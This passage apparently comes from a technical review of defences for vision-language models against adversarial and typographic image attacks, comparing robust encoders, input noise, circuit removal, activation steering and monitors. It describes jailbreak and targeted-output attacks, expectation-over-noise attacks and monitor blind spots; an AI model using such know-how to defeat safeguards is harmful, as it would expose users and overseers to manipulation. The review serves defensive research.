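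| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions: clean | Captions: weaker attack | Captions: stronger attack | Questions: clean | Questions: stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.34 | 5.06 | 1.09 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 38.98 | 13.03 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 30.26 | 11.18 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained adversarially on ImageNet only | 54.33 | 20.32 | 7.26 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
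| AdvXLCLIP-L, trained adversarially on web image-text pairs | 96.10 | 64.10 | 41.57 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of projector and language model | 92.11 | 65.33 | 43.47 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L keeps 43% of its clean caption score under the stronger attack, compared with 15% for FARE and 1% for CLIP. It also loses less on clean images than FARE. Size doesn't explain its lead, because it is the same size as CLIP's encoder. FARE looks three times as robust under the weaker attack as under the stronger one.

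Malik and colleagues also fine-tuned the full language model around each encoder, and FARE's average caption score under the stronger attack was about 13.6, hardly better than before. This weakens the objection that LLaVA's other parts had learned to work with AdvXLCLIP-L, while FARE is designed to be swapped in.

They conclude that adversarial training has to include text as well as images, and that scale without text isn't enough. But their comparison can't separate the effect of text from that of scale, because the only encoder they put into LLaVA that was trained without text, ViT-B/16, was also smaller and trained on far less data. Testing a large encoder trained adversarially on web images without captions would settle the question.

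The question-answering scores are also easy to misread. On VQAv2, the best model in the table scored 42.8% under the stronger attack, but other open models score 39–43% on that benchmark without the picture. Under attack, this model may have been doing little more than guessing from the question. FARE scored 19.1%, well below guessing, because an attacker can push a model towards wrong answers. The caption scores are better evidence that some information from the picture survives the attack.

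Training an encoder to be this robust takes a lot of computing power. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a similar but larger encoder on several billion images, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. With this encoder, LLaVA scored 76.4 on COCO captions at 8/255, compared with 30.4 with FARE in the same test. A company that already trains its own encoder could add the attacks to that training, but most people who build on open models would have to rely on someone else to publish a robust one.

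### Why the same training ruins an ordinary model

The last row of the table shows the results of adding a second round of adversarial training. In this round, the perturbations are computed through the whole model, with a budget of 4/255 and three steps per image. The projector and language model learn to give the correct answer despite the perturbations, while the encoder's weights stay fixed. Under the stronger attack, this raised the caption score by about two points and accuracy on questions by more than four percentage points. On clean images, the caption score fell by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

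A larger encoder achieves a similar improvement without the second round. After ordinary LLaVA training, AdvXLCLIP-H averaged 44.2 on attacked captions. Its clean average was 100.0, almost exactly the same as CLIP's. The second round therefore helps, but the encoder provides most of the protection.

The same training failed badly when applied to a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The model still had almost no robustness to the stronger attack, under which it scored 1.3 on COCO and 0.4 on Flickr30k.

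Malik and colleagues suggest that the training destabilises the alignment between image and text when the visual features are fragile. A simple mechanism could explain this. An attack within the budget can move ordinary CLIP's vectors almost anywhere, so during training the language model receives vectors that encode a lamp, paired with a caption about a dog. It can't recover the dog from them, and the easiest way to lower its loss is to rely less on the image. Consistent with this, accuracy on clean VQAv2 questions fell from 75.5% to 49.0%, not far above what models achieve without the image.

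FARE also starts from ordinary CLIP and doesn't collapse. The difference is probably that FARE changes the encoder, which is the part the attack disrupts, and trains it to match an exact vector, a much more precise target than the words of an answer.

Wang, Xie and colleagues had seen the same failure in 2025. When they trained a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder on attacked images, it collapsed completely, but the same procedure improved a LLaVA model with their hardened encoder. Their method also trains the encoder, at a twentieth of the usual learning rate, so freezing the encoder is unlikely to be the only cause of the collapse.

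The studies differ on whether to keep training a hardened encoder. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, updating it during the second round lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean scores rose slightly. They recommend leaving it fixed. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated theirs, and accuracy on VQAv2 at 8/255 still rose from 41.1% to 52.4%. They trained against a stronger attack, which may have helped preserve the encoder's robustness. They didn't try a frozen encoder, which might have done better still.

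### Chosen sentences

The scores above measure how badly an attacker can spoil an answer. Making the model write a particular sentence, such as one with a link to a phishing site, is more difficult, and hardened encoders do better against such attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP wrote the target sentence every time, even at 2/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, it never did at 2/255 or 4/255, though the attack ran for 10,000 steps. They conclude that stealthy attacks on users "are no longer possible" with their encoder.

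That holds for the smallest changes but not for somewhat larger ones. At 16/255, Wang, Xie and colleagues succeeded in 65% of attempts against FARE and 3.3% against their own best model. At 8/255 they succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts against FARE, while Malik and colleagues found that most attacks at that budget worked. Malik and colleagues ran the attack for twice as many steps, which may explain part of the gap. Schlarmann and colleagues had noticed that an attack on ordinary CLIP was much less successful with 500 steps than with 10,000.

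When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their hardened models at a perturbation limit of 16/255, the resulting images began to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing. Showing the model the sentence was apparently the best remaining way to make it write that sentence. This is partly encouraging, because people can notice writing, but it also means that a robust encoder pushes attackers towards typographic attacks.

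### Jailbreaks

Both groups that tested jailbreaks used a version of Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack, and neither trained its encoder specifically to resist it. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests. With no attack, it complied with 12 when using ordinary CLIP and 13 when using FARE, so FARE did not reduce compliance in that case. At an attack budget of 16/255, the numbers rose to 24 with CLIP and 15 with FARE, and at 64/255 they rose to 36 and 23. FARE blocked most of the attack's effect at the smaller budget and a smaller share at the larger one. The researchers call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

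Malik and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic language and counted the answers that a classifier rated as toxic:

| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training | 196 | 252 | 261 |

AdvXLCLIP-L resisted the attack at every budget, while FARE did worse than ordinary CLIP at the largest. The search can't have been very thorough, because the count for ordinary CLIP fell from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255. Any image allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so a perfect attacker would never do worse with the larger budget. A better attack might raise all of these numbers. The table also has no results for clean images, so we can't tell how many of the 196 toxic answers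 the attack caused.

Producing toxic language is different from helping with a dangerous task. A perturbation budget also makes less sense for jailbreaks, because a user who attacks the model has no reason to hide changes to the image and can submit pure static.

### Adding noise to the picture

Developers who can't replace the encoder can instead add random noise to each image before the model processes it, which is much easier. Malik and colleagues found that this raised the performance under attack of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders, and largely preserved its performance on clean images.

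Noise can weaken the attack because a real encoder isn't linear. The attacker tunes the perturbation to the slopes around one exact image, and noise moves the image to a nearby point where the slopes differ, so the changes no longer add up as well. In the linear model described earlier, noise would be useless because it would barely change the total.

Malik and colleagues measured this by comparing the vectors for an attacked image with those for its clean original, after the projector. With ordinary CLIP, the cosine similarity was 0.53 without noise and rose to 0.71 as they added noise. The noise moved the vectors of clean images much less than those of attacked ones. They argue that CLIP handles an ordinary photograph and noisy versions of it alike because it saw a huge variety of pictures in training, whereas an attack has to push the image into an unusual and unstable region. In their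 adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so adding noise could raise it only slightly.

An attacker who expects noise can prepare for it by searching for a perturbation that works on average over many random draws η:

$$\max_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(\theta;x+\delta+\eta,y)\big]$$

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this test for any defence that relies on randomness, and notes that a moderate number of draws is often enough to defeat such a defence. Malik and colleagues ran such a test, and noise still helped. They nevertheless say that the protection does not extend to a fully informed, adaptive attacker, and call noise a practical "black-box" defence, by which they mean that the attacker has the model's weights and lacks only the details of how the image is processed at inference. A defence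 that depends on keeping only those details secret is weak, especially if many products use the same method.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) examined several randomised defences and found that they were just as robust with the randomness removed. Randomness can even help an attacker who is able to try repeatedly. If an image gets past the noise one time in ten, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Noise may also have side effects in models that drop image tokens to save time, since random noise alone made such models keep the wrong tokens.

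Warning the model in the prompt that the image might have been altered takes even less work. Malik and colleagues found that this barely helped a model using ordinary CLIP under the stronger attack.

### What a hardened encoder leaves exposed

Most of these experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, and the rest used OpenFlamingo, which is about as old. Current models have different encoders and accept larger images, and their encoders are often trained along with the rest of the model. The lesson about starting from a robust encoder may well apply to them, but the scores will probably differ.

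The protection also weakens quickly as the attacker is allowed larger pixel changes. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the average caption score under the weaker attack fell from 81.5 at a limit of 4/255 to 64.1 at 8/255. Neither limit applies to an attacker who can place a conspicuous sticker or border in a picture.

On clean images, hardened encoders do the most harm to reading text. LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L. Hardened encoders also cope badly with some natural kinds of image degradation. From the mildest to the heaviest simulated fog, LLaVA's COCO caption score fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 84% with FARE and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. For low contrast, the losses were 31%, 94% and 95%. Fog and low contrast both shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and an encoder trained to ignore small differences may have little information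 left to use. Developers of driving or security systems would have to weigh these losses against the risk of an attack, which may be much rarer than fog.

A developer who runs ordinary CLIP alongside a hardened encoder to restore the lost accuracy gives up most of the robustness. Malik and colleagues tried this with AdvXL-G, a relative of AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the weaker attack at 8/255, the average score on three benchmarks was 43.5 with AdvXL-G alone, 6.7 with CLIP alone and 8.0 with both. The attacker only has to corrupt the weaker encoder, because the language model cannot detect which encoder's output is corrupted. Hardening therefore works only if it covers every route by which the image reaches the language model.

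Adversarial training makes an encoder represent accurately what an image shows, so even a perfectly robust encoder would still pass on any written instructions or harmful meaning the image contains.

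## Can the parts that carry an attack be found and switched off?

Typographic attacks still work on a hardened encoder. But if only a few attention heads transmit information about the words in a picture, a developer could switch off those heads without changing the rest of the model. Researchers call a set of components that together perform one function a *circuit*.

### Removing the heads that read

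Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, tried this on CLIP used as an image classifier. CLIP's encoder adds an extra vector, the *class token*, to the vectors for the image patches, and this token gathers information from the patches through attention. CLIP then classifies the picture by comparing the token's final vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Sticking a note that reads "pizza" on a cat can make CLIP classify the picture as pizza.

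To find out where the written word enters the class token, the researchers printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in the 100-class ImageNet-100 dataset. At every layer of five CLIP models of different sizes, they trained one probe to predict the object and another to predict the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy on the word stayed low for the first half, then climbed steeply and exceeded 99% at the final layer. Attention usually raised the accuracy of both probes, while the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, tended to lower it. Attention heads in the second half of the network therefore seemed to supply the word.

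The next step was to rank the heads. Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so they knew which patches contained writing, and gave each head *h* a score:

$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{j\in \text{text}}a_j(x)}{\sum_j a_j(x)}$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch *j* of image *x* in head *h*. The fraction is the share of the head's attention to the image that goes to the written text. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All of them were in the second half of the model, and the word probe's accuracy rose sharply only after the layers that contain them.

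The method then removes heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one. Removing a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero while leaving its effect on the patches unchanged. The method keeps a removal only if it improves accuracy on pictures with added text. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

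| CLIP model | Heads removed | Ordinary pictures: before | After | Pictures with added text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 (5.6%) | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 (10.1%) | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 (6.2%) | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 (6.0%) | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 (4.5%) | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% |

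The largest gain was 22.06 percentage points, in ViT-G. Across the five models, the method recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the added text. It also gained 9 to 31 points on three collections of typographic attacks that use sticky notes, so the heads respond to more than the printed labels used to find them.

A head could attend to writing without passing it on, so Hufe and colleagues also ran a causal test. They fixed the share of attention, α, that the class token gives itself in each circuit head, and scaled its attention to the image patches to total 1 − α. At α = 1, these heads add nothing from the picture to the class token. Raising α made the model less likely to answer with the printed word, and lowering it made the attack stronger. This change in both directions is good evidence that these heads pass on the word.

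### What the model loses

The heads that carry an attacker's word also carry other words, so switching them off makes CLIP worse at reading. On a benchmark where CLIP must pick the word in a picture from a list, ViT-L's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Across models and list lengths, the drop ranged from 8 to 30 points. The one-point limit on lost accuracy couldn't prevent this because it covers only object recognition. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading.

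A much simpler defence did better in the same study. It finds writing with text-detection software and blurs it before CLIP processes the picture. ViT-G scored 79.6% on pictures with added text when using this defence, compared with 68.8% after removing heads, and accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by at most 0.3 points in any model. However, blurring destroys the text and adds a step for every picture, whereas a developer removes the heads only once. A developer who cares only about accuracy would still have little reason to remove heads instead.

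Hufe and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker. They argue that such a test isn't feasible because written words, unlike pixel values, can't be optimised by following a gradient. But an attacker can also search by trial and error, so this isn't a convincing reason to skip the test.

### Finding the heads without labels

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, presented a successor that looks at what each head transmits as well as where it attends. For every head in the last fifth of the network, they trained a *sparse dictionary*, which rewrites the head's output as a combination of a few entries from a long list of learned features. They then collected the images that activate each feature most strongly and measured how alike those images are:

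$$\text{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is CLIP's vector for image *i*, and *N* is the number of images that activate feature *c*. The score is high for a feature that responds to pictures that resemble each other, such as those of Siamese cats. It is low for a feature that responds to writing, because book covers, watermarks and product labels have little else in common. The method switches off heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. It needs no class labels or pictures with added text.

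A second score, labelled text attribution in the table, measures how strongly the patches with writing drive a head's features. It requires images with text added at known places, but still no class labels. The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. The last column covers pictures to which an image generator added neon signs, street signs, watermarks and the like.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 (attack collection) | Disentangling (sticky notes) | Generated signs |
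|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Similarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Similarity score with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points, but that comes from the Disentangling collection, which has fewer than 200 pictures. The similarity score also cost the largest model 3.3 points on ordinary pictures. The *gate* in the last row reduced this loss to 0.4 points. It switches off a head only when the head's output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures:

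$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

φ(*x*) is the size of the head's contribution to the class token for picture *x*, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on text-free pictures, and θ is a threshold chosen for each model.

Liu and colleagues also switched off 20 random sets of heads in each model, each set the same size as the selected one. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked pictures by between −5.1 and +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 to 12 points. Switching off the selected heads worked better than the best of the 20 random sets in every model, although the margin in the largest model was only 0.2 points. This makes it hard to argue that just any damage to the late layers would have had the same effect.

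The heads seem to respond to text whether or not it makes sense. When the researchers replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads by text attribution stayed almost the same in the smallest model and fairly similar in a larger one. The defence therefore doesn't depend on particular words, but it also can't distinguish a hostile instruction from harmless text such as a price tag.

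Liu and colleagues describe their method as a static defence against a static family of attacks. They didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it, and they warn that writing unlike the text used to find the heads might evade it.

### Why the effect fades in multimodal models

CLIP's class token is a strict bottleneck for a classifier that receives nothing else about the picture. LLaVA and similar models, however, pass the patch vectors to the language model. Hufe and colleagues warned that written words in the picture could still reach the language model through these vectors, and Liu and colleagues' experiments support the warning.

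They repeated the procedure on the encoders of three families of multimodal models, this time setting the selected heads' output to zero for every token. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text:

| Model | No attack | Easy attack: heads on | Heads off | Hard attack: heads on | Heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 94.8% | 50.7% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 46.9% |
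| Qwen3-VL 8B | 95.1% | 74.2% | 76.3% | 64.9% | 66.6% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.4% | 63.9% | 63.8% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

The easy attack lowered Gemma-3's score by 44 points, and switching off the heads recovered only one of them. Switching off random heads from the same layers worked just as well against the easy attack, though slightly worse against the hard one. Qwen3-VL's improvement is too large to be chance, but is only about two points. InternVL3.5 didn't improve at all. When the researchers repeated the search on that model, they found largely different heads in its deeper layers, which suggests that it has no stable circuit for the method to find.

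A likely explanation is that information about the words doesn't need to move between patches. The vectors for the patches that show letters already describe those letters, and the language model can read the words from them. In a CLIP classifier, that information has to reach the class token, and a few attention heads carry it there. A multimodal model has no such step, so the developer would have to remove the writing from the patch vectors or stop the language model from using it.

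### Disrupting harmful output

Defences inside the language model can instead target the harmful answer, whatever input produced it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tune a model using a small set of added weights. These change how the model represents harmful output, so that its activations become useless for continuing a harmful answer. The method does this without locating a circuit, despite its name.

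Training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, because a safety-trained model would otherwise refuse and never enter the state the researchers want to disrupt. The other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals. With $h_{\text{old}}$ for the original model's activations and $h_{\text{new}}$ for those of the model in training, the two losses are

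$$L_s=\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{new}}(x_s),h_{\text{old}}(x_s))\big),\qquad L_r=\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r)-h_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

where $x_s$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ an ordinary one. $L_s$ reaches zero once the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones, so that nothing of the original harmful direction remains. $L_r$ keeps activations for ordinary text where they were. The total loss at step *t* of *T* is

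$$L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

Training therefore starts by concentrating on disruption and ends by giving both aims equal weight.

The defence lowered the average success rate of text attacks on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's conversation quality score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Zou and colleagues argue that the defence should also work on attacks it was never trained against, because the activations behind a harmful answer are much the same whichever attack produced it. If so, training on text should also protect against attacks that use images.

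Rando and colleagues tested that prediction on Chameleon-7B. They protected the model using text alone, then computed jailbreak images directly against the protected model, using a network that imitates the tokenizer. With one image per request, the success rate fell from 71.3% to 0.0% for one version of the attack and from 70.0% to 3.8% for the other. Text suffixes succeeded 10.0% of the time, down from 63.8%. When the attacker removed the refusal direction from the model's activations, the protection reduced the success rate from 81.3% to at most 5.0%. A defence that only strengthened the model's tendency to refuse would probably have failed this test.

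Even so, 3.8% is probably too low. A single image computed on 20 other requests succeeded on 10.0% of the test requests. Someone attacking one request at a time could use that image, so the search for individual images can't have found the best ones available.

Under the attack with a 0.0% success rate, the protected model refused about two-thirds of the requests, so about a third of its answers were neither refusals nor successful jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues write that Circuit Breakers often made models unusable, with answers full of stray symbols. Gibberish is an acceptable reply to a dangerous request, but a developer would also need to know how often the protected model gives it in reply to ordinary pictures. Rando and colleagues didn't measure this.

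Three months before the Chameleon study, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported a 100% attack success rate against text models with this defence when attackers could write directly into the input vectors. An image gives an attacker less control than that, so this result is compatible with the low success rates on Chameleon. But those low rates are not evidence that the harmful state cannot be reached.

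### Subtracting a direction

Other defences steer the activations while the model runs, as Lin and colleagues did with sound. Many assume that an image shifts the language model's activations in a direction that weakens its refusals, and that subtracting this direction restores the refusals.

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared several such defences on five open models at three layers each. One defence measures how ordinary images shift the activations, averages the shifts to get a direction *u* of length 1, and subtracts it:

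$$h'=h-\lVert\Delta h(x)\rVert\,u$$

Δ*h*(*x*) is the shift that an ordinary image causes for request *x*, so the correction is as large as the image's effect. As a control, the researchers subtracted a vector of the same length in a random direction.

The test of LLaVA-1.5-7B used 63 requests that the model always refused as plain text. With a jailbreak image attached, it refused 15.9% of them. Subtracting the image direction at layer 16 raised the refusal rate to 61.9%, while subtracting the random direction left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the image direction worked clearly better than subtracting the random one in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer, and its effect grew from the early to the late layer in all five models.

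However, ordinary and jailbreak images shifted the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.99, so the direction isn't specific to attacks. It seems to indicate that an image is present, and subtracting it makes the model behave more as it does with text alone. For Qwen2.5-VL, the best defence was an instruction to ignore the image. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures hardly changed when the researchers subtracted the direction, so the model must still have been using the image, at least for simple questions.

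The measured benefit depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues looked for typical refusal phrases at the start of the answer, and by that measure the subtraction raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points. When another language model judged the answers, the average gain was only 8 points. By this second measure, the models already declined or deflected 81–95% of the requests with the jailbreak image attached, before the subtraction. Much of the 41-point gain may therefore come from answers that became more explicit refusals without becoming much safer.

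No defence was best for every model. The directions also didn't transfer between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B. Although the two models' vectors have the same number of dimensions, their image directions were almost perpendicular, and using one model's direction in the other restored essentially no refusals. A developer would have to measure the direction for each model, which takes only minutes. Yin and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt to the defence, and they note that an attacker who knew the direction could try to avoid it.

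### A claim to have located unsafe channels

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026), Fu, Lou and colleagues made the stronger claim that they could locate and repair the components responsible for unsafe behaviour. They blocked one layer after another and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. The success rate changed most at layers 12–14 in Qwen2.5-VL and layers 16–18 in LLaVA-OneVision. Within those layers, bypassing the feed-forward networks had more effect than disabling the selective part of attention.

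In both cases, blocking made jailbreaks more successful. This suggests these layers help the model refuse, which is nearly the opposite of an unsafe channel. They may still be a good place to intervene, but the experiment doesn't show that an attack travels through them.

The repair removes many directions at once. Fu and colleagues collected activations from harmful and ordinary inputs and looked for directions *u* in which the harmful ones vary much more than the ordinary ones:

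$$\lambda=\frac{u^\top C_m u}{u^\top C_b u}$$

$C_m$ and $C_b$ are covariance matrices for the harmful and ordinary activations, and $u^\top C u$ is the variance along *u*. A direction with a variance of 8 for harmful inputs and 2 for ordinary ones has λ = 4. The method keeps the 256 directions with the highest values, removes each activation's component along them and puts back a little of what an ordinary activation would have there:

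$$h'=(I-UU^\top)h+\beta\,UU^\top h_{\text{benign}}$$

The columns of *U* are the chosen directions, and β sets how much to put back. The researchers call this *safety subspace projection*. They compute separate sets of directions for image and text tokens and blend the two corrections.

For Qwen2.5-VL, the projection lowered the attack success rate from 20.0% to 6.6% on JailBreakV and from 36.3% to 8.7% on MM-SafetyBench, two collections of ready-made jailbreaks. For adversarial perturbations at 64/255, the rate fell from 73.2% to 10.7%. Removing a random set of directions had almost no effect, so the defence depends heavily on which directions are removed. The image half of the correction mattered most against perturbations designed to draw out toxic language, which succeeded 46.1% of the time without it and 4.6% of the time against the full method.

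The choice of layers mattered much less. Fu and colleagues applied the projection to different parts of each network and measured the average attack success rate:

| Part of the network | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 12.1% | 26.8% |
| Middle layers | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Late layers | 13.8% | 23.8% |

Treating the middle layers worked best in both models, and Fu and colleagues take this as confirmation that they had found the right place. But in Qwen2.5-VL, treating the early layers was only 0.6 points worse. The middle range also covers layers 10–18, so it can't show that layers 12–14 are special. If one small part of the network carried the harmful information, treating a different part should have been much less effective. The small gap fits better with harmful information being present, and removable, at many depths.

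Yin and colleagues' results don't support a special role for the middle layers either. In the same Qwen2.5-VL model, subtracting the image direction raised the refusal rate by 12 points at layer 7, 23 at layer 14 and 62 at layer 21. The two studies removed different things and scored the answers differently, but if the harm had a well-defined location, it should have shown up in both.

Some of the improvement in the other model is also uncertain. Fu and colleagues report a JailBreakV attack success rate of 45.7% for the undefended LLaVA-OneVision in their main comparison, but 22.0% in a later one. After the projection, the rate is 7.0% in both. They do not describe any attack computed through the projection, which an adaptive attacker would use.

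### When a function is separable enough to remove

A developer can remove a function cleanly if it depends on a few components that nothing else in the model can replace, and if users don't need it. A CLIP classifier's ability to read text in images comes close to meeting the first condition, and some medical uses meet the second. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model that classifies photographs of skin lesions, a task that doesn't require reading. On one collection of melanoma images, adding text lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. After the attention heads used for reading were removed, accuracy was 81.4% on the images with added text and 84.4% on the unaltered ones.

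An assistant that handles documents or operates a computer needs to read text, but the gate in Liu and colleagues' method would switch off the reading heads whenever text appears, even when the user wants the model to read it. Removing a circuit that looks sufficient for an attack also may not stop the attack. Kim and colleagues found that when the most important heads in the language model are off, the remaining heads can take over much of their function.

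Harmful output is easier to tell from useful output than hostile writing is from ordinary writing, because few legitimate users need instructions for a weapon. This favours methods such as Circuit Breakers, which act where different attacks lead to the same kind of answer. Requests that only sound dangerous are still hard to tell from harmful ones. Safety subspace projection raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on a set of these harmless requests from 15.1% to 21.9%, while refusals on ordinary questions about pictures rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

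Prompt injection leaves even less to remove, because the assistant must be able to read text and carry out requests for its user. The harm depends on whose instruction it follows, and none of these methods was used to look for a component that tracks who gave an instruction.

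## Can a filter or monitor on the channel catch attacks?

A monitor scores each input without changing the model and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The system can then refuse the request or ask a person to check it. Developers can add a monitor to a model they can't retrain, and update the monitor when new attacks appear. Which attacks it can catch depends on where along the channel it is placed.

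### Four places to look

| Place | What a monitor there can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image or recording | Pixel or sound patterns that noise removal destroys | Very small perturbations, and the meaning of visible words |
| Encoder and projector output | Vectors unlike those of ordinary pictures | Written instructions, which produce ordinary vectors, and anything that depends on the user's question |
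| Language model's activations | The picture and the question together, including signs that the model recognises a harmful request | Attacks that leave those signs looking normal |
| Text version (caption, extracted words or transcript) | Written and spoken requests, in a form that existing text filters can judge | Perturbations, and whatever the text leaves out |

Some requests are harmful only when the image and text are combined. A photograph of a pill bottle is harmless, and so is "How many of these should I put in his drink?" when asked about sugar lumps. A monitor needs both the picture and the question to detect the harm, so monitoring only the image or the encoder is not enough. For a closed model, only the company that runs it can monitor activations.

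### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a monitor catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general,

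$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

where *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

The rates in this example are close to those researchers report. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a text-only model's activations as the model writes. Across 12 kinds of jailbreak, the monitor had an average defence rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate below 1.5%.

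For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Tests rarely include enough harmless inputs to establish a rate that low. If a monitor raises no alarms on 1,000 harmless inputs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%, and then only 3% of its alarms would be real.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If one input in 100 is an attack, 49% of the alarms in the example are real. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a slower second check. At the example's original attack rate, a second monitor with the same rates and independent errors would raise the share of real alarms to 47%, and the pair would still catch 90% of attacks. The errors won't be fully independent in practice, because an odd but harmless picture may trigger both monitors.

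Many studies report a different measure, the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false alarms for practical use, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

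### From the pixels to the language model

The most direct comparison of places comes from Yan and colleagues, who tested how easily monitors could detect their attack on compressed models and three related attacks, all limited to changes of 2/255. They compared three monitors:

- *Feature Squeezing* works on the raw input. It alters the image slightly and measures how much the model's answer changes.
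- *Mahalanobis-Max* works on the encoder's output. It measures how far the vectors lie from those of clean images, allowing for their normal variation.
- *ML-ATD* takes activations from several layers of the encoder, from both sides of the projector and from several layers of the language model.

For ML-ATD, Yan and colleagues found the direction from clean and randomly perturbed images to attacked ones at each point by subtracting average activations, as in steering. For a new image, the monitor measures how far the activations lie along each direction and combines the results within each stage. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

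| Attack | Raw input | Encoder output | ML-ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' attack | 2.4% | 13.4% | 49.7% |
| January 2026 attack on the token ranking | 2.7% | 46.8% | 53.3% |
| CAGE, which disrupts the encoder's features | 14.7% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Simple attack on the encoder's attention | 6.4% | 27.8% | 80.1% |

Flagging 5% of images at random would catch 5% of attacks, so the input check did worse than chance on two of the four. It also had an advantage that a deployed monitor wouldn't have, because it scored the model's answers against the correct ones.

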